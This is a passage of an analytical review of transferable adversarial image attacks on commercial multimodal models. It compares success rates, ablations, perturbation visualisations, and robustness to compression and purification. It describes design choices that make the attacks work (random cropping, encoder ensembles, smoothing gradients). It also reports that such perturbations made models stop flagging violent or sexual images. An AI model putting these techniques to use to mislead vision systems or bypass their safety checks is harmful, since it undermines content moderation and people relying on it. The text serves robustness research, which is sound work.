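| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 87 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 72 | 88 |

With 100 pairs, a rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way from the choice of pairs alone. Results also vary between runs. In other tables in the same paper, M-Attack-V2 scores 68 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 58 per cent on GPT-6 Luna, apparently with the same settings. M-Attack-V2 still beats M-Attack in the larger test, but small differences between the GPT-6 models mean little.

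Some models' replies now include more of the target's detail. With M-Attack-V2 images, 48 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5.5's replies matched every keyword, compared with 20 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's.

The models differ more at smaller budgets. At a budget of 4, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 13 to 20 per cent of images with the three GPT-6 models, and no other attack did better. On Grok 4.7 it still succeeded on 57 per cent. A copy of the owl photograph would have to be reduced to one thirty-second of its original contrast to fit within this budget. If planted content explains the result on Grok, the model must be detecting extremely faint pictures.

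The source image also affects the success rate. Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual photographs with chest X-rays and aerial images. On Claude 3.7, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 83 per cent of X-rays and 73 per cent of aerial images. In a separate test of the model's extended-reasoning mode, it succeeded on 67 per cent of ordinary photographs. The difference may be because an X-ray contains few objects that the model could report instead of the target. The attack doesn't need a source that already resembles the target.

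### GPT and Claude moved in opposite directions

M-Attack succeeded on 95 per cent of images with GPT-4o and 98 per cent with GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, but on only 40 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Its success rate on Claude models instead rose, from 29 per cent on Claude 3.5 to 85 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Part of this could come from a change of judge, since Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to score replies from the earlier models and GPT-6.1 Sol to score replies from the newer ones. M-Attack's success rate was 13 points above the share of replies with at least one keyword on GPT-4o, but 11 points below it on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol may score similarity more strictly than GPT-4o, keywords more leniently, or both. A stricter judge would exaggerate the fall for GPT models and understate the rise for Claude models.

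In two papers from autumn 2026, M-Attack again succeeded less often on GPT models and more often on Claude models than it had in 2025. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reran M-Attack with five surrogates on 1,000 pairs, using GPT-4o as the judge and a threshold of 0.5. The attack succeeded on 22 per cent of pairs with GPT-5.4 and 43 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept M-Attack's original three surrogates and got 29 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 43 per cent on Claude 4.6. At the same threshold in 2025, the rates had been 60 per cent on GPT-4o and 6 per cent on Claude 3.5. The drop for GPT models had therefore happened by GPT-5.4, and the new judge and the choice of surrogates are unlikely to account for the whole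 shift.

Outsiders can't tell whether the encoder, the training or the handling of small images changed. The drop also doesn't mean that GPT models have become robust in general, because a better search removed most of the newer GPT model's apparent gain. Nie and colleagues' method, O-Attack, matches the target in several late layers of each surrogate and also uses captions. With the same three surrogates and the same budget as M-Attack, it succeeded on 77 per cent of images with GPT-5.4 and 82 per cent with Claude 4.6.

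O-Attack's success rate averaged 77 per cent over ten commercial models, ranging from 62 per cent on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 86 per cent on Grok 4.3. It needs a smaller perturbation budget than its predecessors. At a budget of 8, it succeeded on 48 per cent of images, averaged over six of the models, compared with 12 per cent for M-Attack. At a budget of 12, O-Attack succeeded on 67 per cent and M-Attack on 30 per cent.

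The newest models in the autumn papers were tested in August 2026, when Jia and colleagues used IAU-FOA, an extension of FOA-Attack that also varies brightness and colour balance during the search. At the 0.5 threshold, it succeeded on 56 to 61 per cent of images with three GPT-5.6 models, 76 per cent with Claude Opus 5 and 81 per cent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. M-Attack-V2, rerun for comparison, reached 25 to 32 per cent on the GPT-5.6 models and 67 per cent on Claude Opus 5. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table, which use the more lenient threshold.

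### What happens to the source

Two further experiments by Nie and colleagues help show whether the model still reports the source, which both measures leave open. In the first, they asked six commercial models questions about the source photographs. For the harbour, such a question might be how many boats there are. Average accuracy was 61 per cent on unaltered images, 29 per cent after M-Attack and 16 per cent after O-Attack. If the models had seen an owl in addition to the harbour, they should have answered many more of these questions correctly.

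In the second experiment, the models judged whether images with violent, sexual, shocking or illegal content were unsafe. GPT-5.5 flagged 76 per cent of the originals but 9 per cent of the versions altered by O-Attack. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 66 to 1 per cent. Some replies described a violent scene as people walking near a wall, or as a decorated kitchen.

The models largely stop reporting what any person would see in the picture, so they do more than notice faint extra content. This counts against the idea that the model sees what a very sensitive person would see, since such a person would still see the harbour. The planted-content reading can explain the result only if the model also gives the faint content far more weight than people do, or if the perturbation also suppresses the source's own features. General damage to the image could explain some of the wrong answers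 about the source, but not why the replies so often describe the chosen target.

### Vague replies to failed attacks

When an attack fails, the model sometimes calls the image "blurry" or "abstract" instead of describing the source normally. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* puts the share of such replies at around 20 per cent, but its detailed figures vary widely. For failed attacks with AttackVLM, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, the share was 6, 13 and 21 per cent respectively on GPT-4o, 11, 13 and 29 per cent on Claude 3.5, and 45, 76 and 75 per cent on Gemini 2.0.

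Li and colleagues infer that the models detect something unusual but cannot interpret it, because the perturbations lack clear semantic detail. A simpler explanation is that the models may just have been describing a noisier picture. All three attacks had the same limit of 16, but the typical change to a pixel value (its root mean square) was about 10 for AttackVLM, 13 for AnyAttack and 15 for SSA-CWA. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, vague replies increase in the same order.

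Testing the models on images with random noise of the same strength would help decide between these explanations. So would measuring how often they give vague replies to unaltered images, since the test photographs were only 224 by 224 pixels and might look blurry anyway. Without these comparisons, vague replies are weak evidence that missing semantic structure caused the failures.

In the same figures, M-Attack's typical change to the image was about 9, smaller than that of any of the three attacks it outperformed, so the pattern of the changes matters more than their size.

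### Models that reason about the picture

In the 2025 tests, whether a model reasoned before answering made little difference to the attacks' success. M-Attack succeeded on 94 per cent of images with OpenAI's o1, about the same as with GPT-4o. On Claude 3.7 the rate was 35 per cent with reasoning and 37 per cent without, and on Gemini 2.0 it was slightly higher for the reasoning version than for the ordinary one. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, Jia and colleagues still found success rates on o3 of 67 per cent for M-Attack and 81 per cent for FOA-Attack.

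More reasoning did not reliably protect GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 against the altered images. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100, 96 and 99 per cent of images when GPT-5 reasoned at low, medium and high effort. With GPT-5.5, Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack's success rose from 64 per cent without reasoning to 70 per cent at high effort. In one of their examples, the model described the target only when it reasoned. They conclude that reasoning can amplify the error, but the six-point difference is no larger than the variation between repeated tests of M-Attack-V2.

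Reasoning in words may come too late to correct the encoder's error, but o3 can also zoom in on part of an image and process it again. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98 per cent of images with o3 at the 0.3 threshold. Zhao and colleagues sort o3's responses into no reasoning, simple reasoning, and reasoning with zooming. In an example of the last type, o3 enlarged the central area, which its response described as uncertain, but its final answer was still close to the target.

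Zooming in may not give o3 an independent second look, because it crops and enlarges part of the image, and the search in M-Attack-V2 favours perturbations that survive cropping and enlarging. The enlarged area would then give o3 more evidence for the owl, and its remark about artefacts would do little to counter that evidence. A better test of whether the model can recover the harbour would be to have it look again through a transformation that was not used in the attack's search.

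## What can be seen in the perturbations themselves

Researchers make a perturbation visible by subtracting the source image from the altered one and amplifying the small positive and negative differences into a picture. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li and colleagues multiply every change by five and increase sharpness and saturation to one and a half times normal. At a budget of 16, the largest changes become 80 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. The one-eighth copy of the owl photograph would appear at five eighths of its original contrast, easily enough to recognize it.

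Multiplying the pixel changes keeps them in proportion, but sharpening exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels, and extra saturation turns slight tints into strong colours. Neither sharpening nor saturation would produce a recognisable shape, such as an owl, from random noise, but both make it hard to judge how prominent a shape is in what the model receives.

### Shapes, templates and fine detail

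Li and colleagues found almost no recognisable content in AttackVLM's perturbations. SSA-CWA's and AnyAttack's perturbations contained rough shapes without fine detail, and AnyAttack's also had an obvious template-like pattern. M-Attack's perturbations showed finer, more local detail.

This ranking only loosely matches how successful the attacks were. SSA-CWA and AnyAttack both produced rough shapes, yet AnyAttack was far more successful on GPT-4o. The visual comparison is also uneven. SSA-CWA makes larger changes than M-Attack, so its perturbations look bolder and cruder under the same amplification.

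The visible structure in a perturbation also depends on the surrogate encoder. When Li and colleagues ran the search on one encoder at a time, patch sizes of 14 and 16 gave fine details, while a patch size of 32 gave a better overall structure. The ensemble combined the two. The encoder's first step may partly explain this difference. CLIP ViT-B/32 divides a 224-by-224 image into 49 squares and turns the 3,072 values in each into 768 numbers. Within a square, the gradient is therefore always a mixture of the same 768 patterns, and at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the encoder's output. With a patch size of 16, each square has only 768 values, so the encoder need not lose any detail at this step. But the three encoders also differ in architecture and training data, so comparing their perturbations does not isolate the effect of patch size.

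Zhao and colleagues compared successes and failures of M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5, Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The successful perturbations showed clearer shapes from the target image. But successful attacks also tended to use neater, more centred target images, which are probably easier to draw and to describe. The comparison must also rest on very few failures, because M-Attack-V2 succeeded on at least 96 per cent of images with GPT-5 and 97 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

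Later papers rely on the same kind of inspection. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced MPCAttack in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. The attack combines CLIP with DINOv2 and a small open multimodal model, and they judged by eye that its perturbations captured the target better than those of earlier attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, MPCAttack succeeded on 78 per cent of images with GPT-4o, compared with 58 per cent for M-Attack. With Claude 3.5, it succeeded on only 8 per cent. The attack does not adapt its perturbations to the model under attack, so their visible content was the same in both cases. Clear structure is therefore not enough for transfer to every model, though it may help with some.

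### What the pixel statistics measure

Li and colleagues support their visual impression with a statistic. They plot the cumulative distribution of the changes in failed perturbations (the share of values at or below each level) and find it close to that of a uniform distribution. They take this as a sign that these perturbations lack structure and detail.

The statistic cannot show this because it does not depend on where the values are. Shuffling the pixels of the one-eighth owl would turn it into noise without changing the distribution. An ordinary, recognisable photograph can also have evenly spread brightness values.

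The paper's own measurements raise a further problem. The table below gives the average sizes of the changes at a budget of 16, converted to a scale of 0 to 255. The last row gives the values for a uniform distribution between −16 and 16.

| Attack | Mean absolute change | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (CLIP ViT-B/32) | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| AnyAttack | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 15.3 |
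| M-Attack | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Uniform distribution | 8.0 | 9.2 |

Of the four attacks, M-Attack has averages closest to those of a uniform distribution, although it is by far the most successful. Its near-uniform averages are unsurprising, given how much its gradients vary from step to step. The two averages don't establish that M-Attack's changes are uniformly distributed, but SSA-CWA's mean does rule out a uniform distribution for its changes. With a mean of 15 and a limit of 16, at least three quarters of SSA-CWA's changes must be larger than 12, compared with a quarter in a uniform distribution.

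The paper also uses "uniform" in a spatial sense. Its heat maps show that failed perturbations are spread evenly over the image, while M-Attack's are concentrated towards the centre, largely because of the geometry of the crops. A heat map records only how much each region changes, so a faint landscape that filled the frame would look as uniform as noise.

A power spectrum treats a picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine grain, and measures the strength of each. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compares perturbations using spectra averaged over 100 images, and finds that its own method, which works through the latent space of a generative model, puts far more of the change into broad waves than other attacks do. The spectrum depends on spatial arrangement, so shuffling the pixels in a picture of an owl would change it, but shifting the waves at random would turn the owl into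 soft clouds and leave the spectrum the same. The spectrum can therefore distinguish broad shapes from grain, but a viewer has to judge whether a shape is an owl.

### A recognition test on image classifiers

The closest thing to a blind recognition test comes from work on image classifiers. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) argued in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* that perturbations contain human-recognisable features hidden by noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) repeated the argument in a longer paper, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. Both papers report the same recognition figures, so they count as one experiment.

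The method assumes that each classifier's perturbation contains part of a recognisable object plus noise peculiar to that classifier. Averaging perturbations of the same image over many classifiers should cancel the noise and assemble the parts. To get more perturbations to average, the researchers also added a little random noise to copies of the image before attacking each one. They used 270 classifiers and 10 noisy copies for each. With $\delta_c$ for the perturbation computed on classifier $c$ and $\eta_{ck}$ for the random noise in copy $k$, the average is

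$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{270}\sum_{c=1}^{270}\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\delta_c(x+\eta_{ck})\Big).$$

Each average therefore combined 2,700 perturbations. If the noise is independent between classifiers, averaging over 270 classifiers reduces it by a factor of about 16. Shapes also appeared without the added noise, but less clearly.

The recognition test used untargeted attacks on 200 photographs from 20 classes, such as sharks, teapots and ambulances. The researchers reversed the sign of each averaged perturbation and matched its brightness and contrast to those of ordinary photographs. Twelve participants viewed each set of 50 images and chose from the 20 classes. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores in each set, average accuracy was 80.7 per cent, whereas guessing would give 5 per cent.

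People took this test for only one attack, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which repeats small gradient steps. For the other comparisons, the researchers used VGG-16, a classifier not used to compute the averaged perturbations. It identified 56 per cent of the averaged BIM perturbations and 38 per cent of those from each of two other attacks. It identified about 5 per cent of perturbations from a single classifier.

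Menn and colleagues took the unusual precaution of letting pixel values go outside the valid range, to keep the perturbation from falsely resembling the photograph. An attack that must produce a valid image can only darken a white pixel. After the sign reversal, that pixel looks bright again, so the perturbation seems to contain more of the photograph than the attack put there. Attacks on commercial models have to use valid images, so the harbour's brightest and darkest areas can leave traces of this kind in the perturbation.

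### People recognised the source

In this test, the correct answer was the class of the original photograph, so participants shown the perturbation of the harbour would have scored a point for answering "harbour". In what Menn and colleagues call the masking effect, the perturbation contains a negative of the object, which lowers the object's contrast when added to the photograph. In what they call the generation effect, the perturbation adds features of another class. M-Attack's visible owl would be an example. They found masking mainly in untargeted attacks and generation mainly in targeted ones.

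Their evidence for generation is much weaker, because it consists of examples without a recognition test. A Siamese cat altered towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen altered towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. The researchers displayed each altered photograph in full with the perturbation amplified, so viewers had the cat itself to help them see a tiger.

They chose similar classes because dissimilar ones gave inconclusive results. Different classifiers found different ways to turn a car into a snake, and these cancelled out in the average. A harbour and an owl are at least as dissimilar, but M-Attack may avoid the problem because its target is a particular photograph, which specifies a pose, colours and a background that the class label "owl" leaves open. Its surrogates are also fewer and more alike than the 270 classifiers.

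*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) reports that the target's features became more pronounced as the source and target classes looked less alike. Its attack set no limit on the size of the perturbation and required each perturbation to work on many images of the source class. Without a size limit, the search could form features that a budget of 16 might leave incomplete.

In the classifier experiments, the researchers also tested how well the perturbations fooled four classifiers outside the average. They kept only the sign of each change and set its size to about 5 on the scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy was 82 per cent both on the original photographs and on photographs with random noise of the same size. It fell to 63 per cent with BIM perturbations from a single classifier (averaged over the three classifiers not used to compute them) and to 13 per cent with the averaged perturbations.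 Averaging had therefore made the perturbations both easier to recognise and better at transferring. This does not show that recognisability caused the transfer, since averaging over many models would also strengthen any unrecognisable pattern that they share.

Menn and colleagues split the averaged perturbations along the outline of the object. Changes inside the outline lowered accuracy to between 32 and 37 per cent, while changes in the background lowered it only to between 61 and 69 per cent, even though the background was larger. They treated everything inside the outline as human-identifiable. But that region also contains any unrecognisable textures that classifiers use to identify the object, so the result doesn't establish whether people can recognise the changes that lowered accuracy.

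Given these experiments, the absence of visible structure in the perturbations that failed against commercial models is not good evidence that they contain none. A perturbation can look like noise and still contribute to a recognisable average. AttackVLM computes its perturbations on a single encoder, so they could also contain parts of the owl that are too weak or incomplete to see.

### How much the target explains

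M-Attack and related methods optimize the perturbation so that surrogate models represent the perturbed image similarly to a target image. An owl in the perturbation is therefore less surprising than it may seem when the target is a photograph of an owl. If the surrogates respond to round eyes and a curved outline, the optimization will tend to draw them, whether or not the closed model also responds to them. This could happen under either the planted-content reading or the shared-sensitivity reading, so a visible owl does little to show which is right.

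This circularity objection is limited, because AttackVLM's image matching also has a target photograph in its objective, and its perturbations show almost nothing. The target explains why any visible object would be an owl and not a lamp, but not why the owl is clear with one method and not with another. M-Attack's cropping is a likely cause of the difference, since it rewards patterns that survive shifts and enlargement. Cropping could also improve transfer in a separate way, in which case it would produce both the visible owl and the attack's success without either causing the other.

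Visible structure can appear even when an attack has no target. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used ensembles of CLIP encoders to compute untargeted universal perturbations, each a single pattern that causes errors when added to almost any photograph. Many of the patterns looked like buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless text. The objective did not specify buildings, so the shapes must have come from the encoders and what they had learned. CLIP encoders trained on aerial and satellite images produced patterns that resembled such images.

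People can recognise buildings in these patterns, but the CLIP encoders associated the patterns with unrelated things, such as cheese. Huang and colleagues contrast this with targeted perturbations, in which people generally see the same thing that models associate with the pattern.

In the same experiments, as the pool of encoders grew, the patterns became clearer to people and the attack became more effective. Averaged over eight classification datasets and nine unseen encoders, the relative loss of accuracy rose from 48 per cent with one surrogate encoder to 69 per cent with a pool of 16 and 76 per cent with a pool of 64. Clarity and success rose together even though the encoders' outputs did not match what people saw, so a similar correlation in M-Attack-V2's successes and failures is only weak evidence that the closed models respond to the visible owl.

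### What inspection can establish

Judging by the published pictures, some perturbations that fool commercial models probably contain recognisable parts of the target. The pictures don't show how often this happens, because readers see only a small selection and the researchers who described them knew the targets. Jia and colleagues say earlier attacks had limited transfer because they didn't exploit fine-grained visual patterns, but nobody seems to have measured how much of that detail people can identify in the perturbations.

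No published study appears to have run a blind recognition test on perturbations that fool commercial models. The user studies by Zhao and colleagues and in *Latent Transfer Attack* asked participants only whether a photograph had been altered. A recognition test could use the design Menn and colleagues used for classifiers, with few changes. With 20 candidate targets and 200 perturbations from both successful and failed attacks, guessing would give about 10 correct answers. Guessing would give 20 or more in fewer than one in 200 such tests, so the test could detect even weak structure.

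A positive result would show that the structure is there but not that it causes the transfer, because visibility is a poor measure of a component's size or effect. Suppose a perturbation with M-Attack's root mean square of 9.2 consists of a faint owl with a root mean square of 3 and unrelated grain. The owl accounts for only about 11 per cent of the perturbation's squared size, but a viewer might notice little else, because the owl's outlines are coherent and the rest looks like noise.

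How much each change affects an encoder depends on how closely the change aligns with that encoder's gradient. The owl could produce most of the effect despite its small size, or the thousands of tiny changes in the grain could together contribute far more. Researchers can calculate each part's contribution for an open surrogate, but for a closed model they would have to test the owl and the grain separately.

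## Controlled comparisons: does the structure cause the transfer?

Researchers have come closest to such a test with ablations. They rerun an attack with one component removed or replaced and measure how far its success rate falls. The images, the budget and the attacked model stay the same, so an ablation gives better evidence about causes than a comparison of whole attacks. The M-Attack paper reports several ablations, with figures for how often each version worked but not for how recognisable its perturbations were. These results can show which parts of the search matter, but any role for visible structure has to be inferred.

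### Which parts of the search matter

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li and colleagues ran M-Attack with random crops of both images, only the source, only the target, and neither. The attack did well with source crops and failed on most images without them. Cropping the target made little difference. The paper is inconsistent about Claude 3.5, with cropping both images slightly ahead in the main text and cropping only the source ahead in the appendix.

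Li and colleagues then replaced the crops with other random changes. Rotating or shifting the image worked fairly well. Colour jitter, which alters the colours at random but leaves every pixel in place, did much worse.

The paper concludes that the search has to work on local parts of the image, but the results allow another explanation. Cropping, rotating and shifting all push part of the picture out of the frame and move the rest relative to the encoder's grid of squares, while colour jitter does neither. Two more tests could separate these effects. One would slide the picture sideways and bring the lost strip back in at the opposite edge, so that everything moves but nothing is removed. The other would paint the margins grey, which removes part of the picture without moving the rest. If sliding worked as well as cropping, tolerance of shifts would matter more than local detail.

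Colour changes might still help when combined with crops, since Li and colleagues tested them only as a replacement for crops. Jia and colleagues, whose 2026 attack varies brightness and colour balance, say the choice of transformations needs further research.

M-Attack also succeeded more often with larger crops. With crops covering 10 to 40 per cent of the image, it succeeded on 57 per cent of images with GPT-4o, 63 per cent with Gemini 2.0 and none with Claude 3.5. With crops covering 50 to 90 per cent, the rates were 95, 85 and 22 per cent. If local detail were all that mattered, the smaller crops should have done at least as well. But small crops often fail to overlap, and a small crop of the owl photograph may show only the branch.

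Using one encoder instead of three lowered both the success rate and the keyword matching rate by about 40 per cent. Li and colleagues also found that combining cropping with the ensemble improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains. This may be because cropping makes a perturbation depend less on one position, while the ensemble makes it depend less on one encoder. Removing only one dependence would then achieve little, because the other could still make the perturbation fail on a closed model. The rule for updating the pixels mattered less. With two alternative rules, success on GPT-4o stayed between 93 and 95 per cent, although it varied more on Gemini 2.0.

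Zhao and colleagues ran similar ablations on M-Attack-V2. Without averaging over crops, its success rate fell from 58 to 44 per cent on GPT-6 Luna and from 68 to 57 per cent on GPT-6 Astra. When they also removed the auxiliary target images, it fell to 32 and 49 per cent respectively. Removing momentum lowered success by 12 points on GPT-6 Luna and did not change it on GPT-6 Astra. With only 100 image pairs, chance could account for part of the smaller differences.

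### Higher similarity on the surrogates, worse transfer

In M-Attack's most revealing comparison, matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer. The high similarity is expected, because Li and colleagues measured it between the whole altered image and the whole target image, which is the quantity that whole-image matching maximises. They attribute the poor transfer to overfitting, and their comparison helps to show what the perturbation overfits to. They removed the crops and the ensemble separately, so the version without crops was still optimised against three encoders. It could nevertheless rely on patterns that raise the similarity only when every pixel sits at one exact place on each encoder's grid. A commercial service may well resize a picture or divide it into tiles before encoding it, and such patterns could then fail even if the service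 used one of the surrogates as its encoder.

This kind of overfitting also occurs with image classifiers. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 images at a perturbation budget of 16. They computed every perturbation on ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, and tested it on other classifiers. An attack with a single large step fooled ResNet-50 on 49 per cent of images and VGG-16 on 55 per cent. Ten smaller steps raised success on ResNet-50 to almost 100 per cent but lowered it on VGG-16 to 37 per cent.

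A third attack in the same benchmark also took ten steps, but it used momentum and adjusted each gradient using the average gradient at nearby images. Its result was the same as the plain ten-step attack's on ResNet-50 and nearly twice as high on VGG-16, at 71 per cent. These attacks were untargeted, so the improvement did not depend on drawing a chosen object. The perturbations might still have hidden recognisable parts of the source, as would be expected from Menn and colleagues' masking effect.

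Similarity on the surrogates therefore predicts transfer poorly, and perturbations made with crops must have some property that helps them transfer and that perturbations made without crops lack. That property could be recognisable detail.

### A possible common cause

Smoothness is another candidate. Cropping and averaging favour perturbations that survive small shifts and changes of size, and such perturbations tend to be coarse. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an encoder responds to a wave pattern at a fixed position in its input. Each crop moves that position relative to the photograph, so averaging over many crops blurs the pattern. If the shifts are spread evenly up to $a$ pixels either way, a wave that repeats every $p$ pixels keeps this fraction of its strength:

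$$\frac{\sin(2\pi a/p)}{2\pi a/p}.$$

For shifts of up to 8 pixels, a wave that repeats every 64 pixels keeps 90 per cent of its strength, while one that repeats every 16 pixels cancels completely.

Smoothness could then be the common cause of the visible structure and the transfer. It could make shapes easier for people to see, because less grain covers them, and it could help the perturbation survive whatever resizing and compression a commercial service applies.

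Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, provide some support for this explanation. Their method, FRA-Attack, splits each gradient into waves and weakens the finer ones before changing any pixels. It multiplies the strength of each wave by

$$\phi(d) = (1-d)^p,$$

where $d$ runs from 0 for the broadest wave to 1 for the finest and $p$ now sets how strongly the filter acts. The filter depends only on the fineness of the wave and uses no information about the target or the encoder. In tests on 1,000 pairs, FRA-Attack's success rate was 12 points higher than that of M-Attack-V2 on Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 points higher on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with smaller gains on OpenAI and Google models. For this comparison, M-Attack-V2 ran without its auxiliary target images.

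FRA-Attack's transfer cannot all be attributed to the filter, because the attack also matches the target's local tokens in a new way. The matching concentrates on rapid variation from one token to the next, which Yuan and colleagues associate with textures and edges. This is compatible with smoothing the gradient, because a perturbation can vary rapidly between tokens and still be smooth at the scale of pixels. Each token represents a square at least 14 pixels wide, so even the fastest alternation between neighbouring tokens repeats no more often than every 28 pixels, whereas the finest wave in the pixels repeats every two.

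An owl's face has detail at that scale too, so FRA-Attack's success is also consistent with the planted-content explanation. If the closed model responds to a faint owl, removing grain that contributes nothing would leave more of the perturbation budget for drawing the owl.

### Compression and purification

If M-Attack-V2 works through coarse patterns, it should survive JPEG compression, which destroys fine ones. JPEG compression cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At a quality setting of 75 with the standard tables, it rounds the strengths of the broadest brightness patterns to multiples of 5 to 8 and those of the finest to multiples of about 50. Random grain with M-Attack's root mean square of 9.2 typically changes the strength of each pattern by about 9. In a smooth part of the photograph,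 most of the fine grain would round to zero, while a broad shape would largely remain.

Zhao and colleagues tested compression at this setting and a stronger treatment, diffusion purification, which adds random noise to the picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. This is intended to remove the perturbation too. The number of noise steps sets the strength, and they used 25 and 75. With the common schedule of 1,000 steps, the added noise would have a root mean square of about 12 at 25 steps and 31 at 75, compared with about 11 for the perturbation.

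The table gives success rates in per cent after each treatment.

| Attack and model | JPEG, quality 75 | Purification, 25 steps | Purification, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA, GPT-4o | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| AnyAttack, GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 91 | 43 | 4 |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-4o | 97 | 72 | 7 |
| M-Attack-V2, Claude 3.7 | 68 | 20 | 6 |
| M-Attack-V2, Gemini 2.5 | 82 | 56 | 8 |

M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99 per cent of untreated images with GPT-4o and 97 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so compression had almost no effect on GPT-4o and a moderate one on Gemini. The attack on GPT-4o therefore does not depend on the perturbation's finest detail. This confirms part of the smoothness explanation, though a faint image of an owl would also survive compression.

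Compression removed some of the detail. On GPT-4o, the share of replies with at least one keyword barely changed, from 91 to 89 per cent, but the share with every keyword fell from 40 to 20 per cent. The coarser part of the perturbation seems to be enough to convey the target's main subject, while some of the action and setting may depend on finer patterns.

AnyAttack succeeded on 42 per cent of uncompressed images in Li and colleagues' tests, but on only 5 per cent of compressed images in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Compression may not explain the difference, because the figures come from different papers and Zhao and colleagues do not report AnyAttack's success on the same images without compression. Their AnyAttack images may have been weak to begin with, since the attack also reached only 5 per cent on GPT-4o in their tests on uncompressed X-rays and aerial photographs. If compression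 did cause the fall, the rough shapes visible in AnyAttack's perturbations were not what made the attack work, because compression should largely preserve them.

SSA-CWA is a problem for the simplest version of the smoothness explanation. Its perturbations also contain coarse shapes, yet its result after compression, 10 per cent, is close to the 9 per cent Li and colleagues found without compression. Coarse shapes that survive compression are therefore not enough for transfer, and the perturbation must also contain the right information about the target.

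M-Attack and its successor, M-Attack-V2, scored almost equally on GPT-4o with unpurified images, at 95 and 99 per cent. After mild purification with 25 noise steps, they scored 43 and 72 per cent. Averaging over crops probably made M-Attack-V2's perturbation more robust, although its changes to the image are also about a fifth larger.

After 75 noise steps, M-Attack-V2 was no better than the attacks that had failed from the start. This result does not help decide between the explanations, because an image generator trained on ordinary photographs tends to remove anything that looks out of place, whether it is grain or a faint owl over a harbour. A more informative test would be to ask people whether they can still find the owl in what remains of the perturbation after mild purification. If they could not, but the attack still worked on most images, the planted-content explanation would be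 hard to defend.

### X-rays and aerial photographs

An attack might also succeed by reusing what is already in the source image, for instance by turning a boat's rigging into branches. M-Attack-V2's success on chest X-rays and aerial photographs, which was not limited to Claude 3.7, counts against this. Zhao and colleagues found success rates of 97 per cent on X-rays and 93 per cent on aerial photographs with GPT-4o, and 95 and 97 per cent with Gemini 2.5.

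Zhao and colleagues argue that an attack that relied on shortcuts in natural images would have lost much of its advantage in this test. The perturbation evidently has to supply the target's content, either as a visible owl or as patterns that only encoders associate with owls. The test does not address shortcuts in how the encoders represent the target, because the targets were still ordinary photographs and the surrogates were the same.

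It also does not separate the effect of the perturbation's content from that of its smoothness. X-rays have few sharp edges and little texture, so a faint drawing and a meaningless coarse pattern would both stand out more in an X-ray than in an image of a busy harbour.

### Writing the perturbation as a sum over resolutions

The clearest demonstration that the search can create visible structure comes from *Ensemble everything everywhere*, in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan kept the goal of an attack the same and changed how they wrote down the perturbation. Instead of adjusting one full-size picture, they adjusted a whole set of pictures, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and added them together:

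$$P = \sum_{r} U_r P_r.$$

Here $P_r$ is a picture with $r$ by $r$ pixels, and $U_r$ enlarges it to full size. The sum can express nothing new, because the full-size picture alone could already represent any perturbation. But it changes which perturbations the search finds first. If $g$ is the gradient for the ordinary pixels and every picture takes a step of size $\eta$, the total changes by

$$\Delta P = \eta \sum_{r} U_r U_r^{\top} g.$$

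The term $U_r^{\top} g$ adds up the slopes over the area that each coarse pixel covers. Suppose for simplicity that $U_r$ copies each coarse pixel into a square block. Each pixel in the 7-by-7 picture then controls a block of 32 by 32, or 1,024, pixels. If the slopes are the same across a block, one step in the 7-by-7 picture changes that block 1,024 times as much as one step in the full-size picture. If the slopes alternate from pixel to pixel, they cancel, and only the finest pictures change. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a smoother method of enlargement, but it also favors broad patterns.

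The effect appeared in stages in an experiment with CLIP encoders and the text "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". An ordinary full-size perturbation looked like noise. Adding random noise to the pixels during the search made some structure faintly visible, and shifting the image at random as well produced recognisable buildings. With all the resolutions included, the result looked like a picture of Cambridge. The random shifts therefore accounted for much of the structure, which fits the importance of cropping in M-Attack.

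*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) extends the method to image generation. With the same sum over resolutions and several CLIP models, it produces images whose power is inversely proportional to the square of spatial frequency, as in ordinary photographs.

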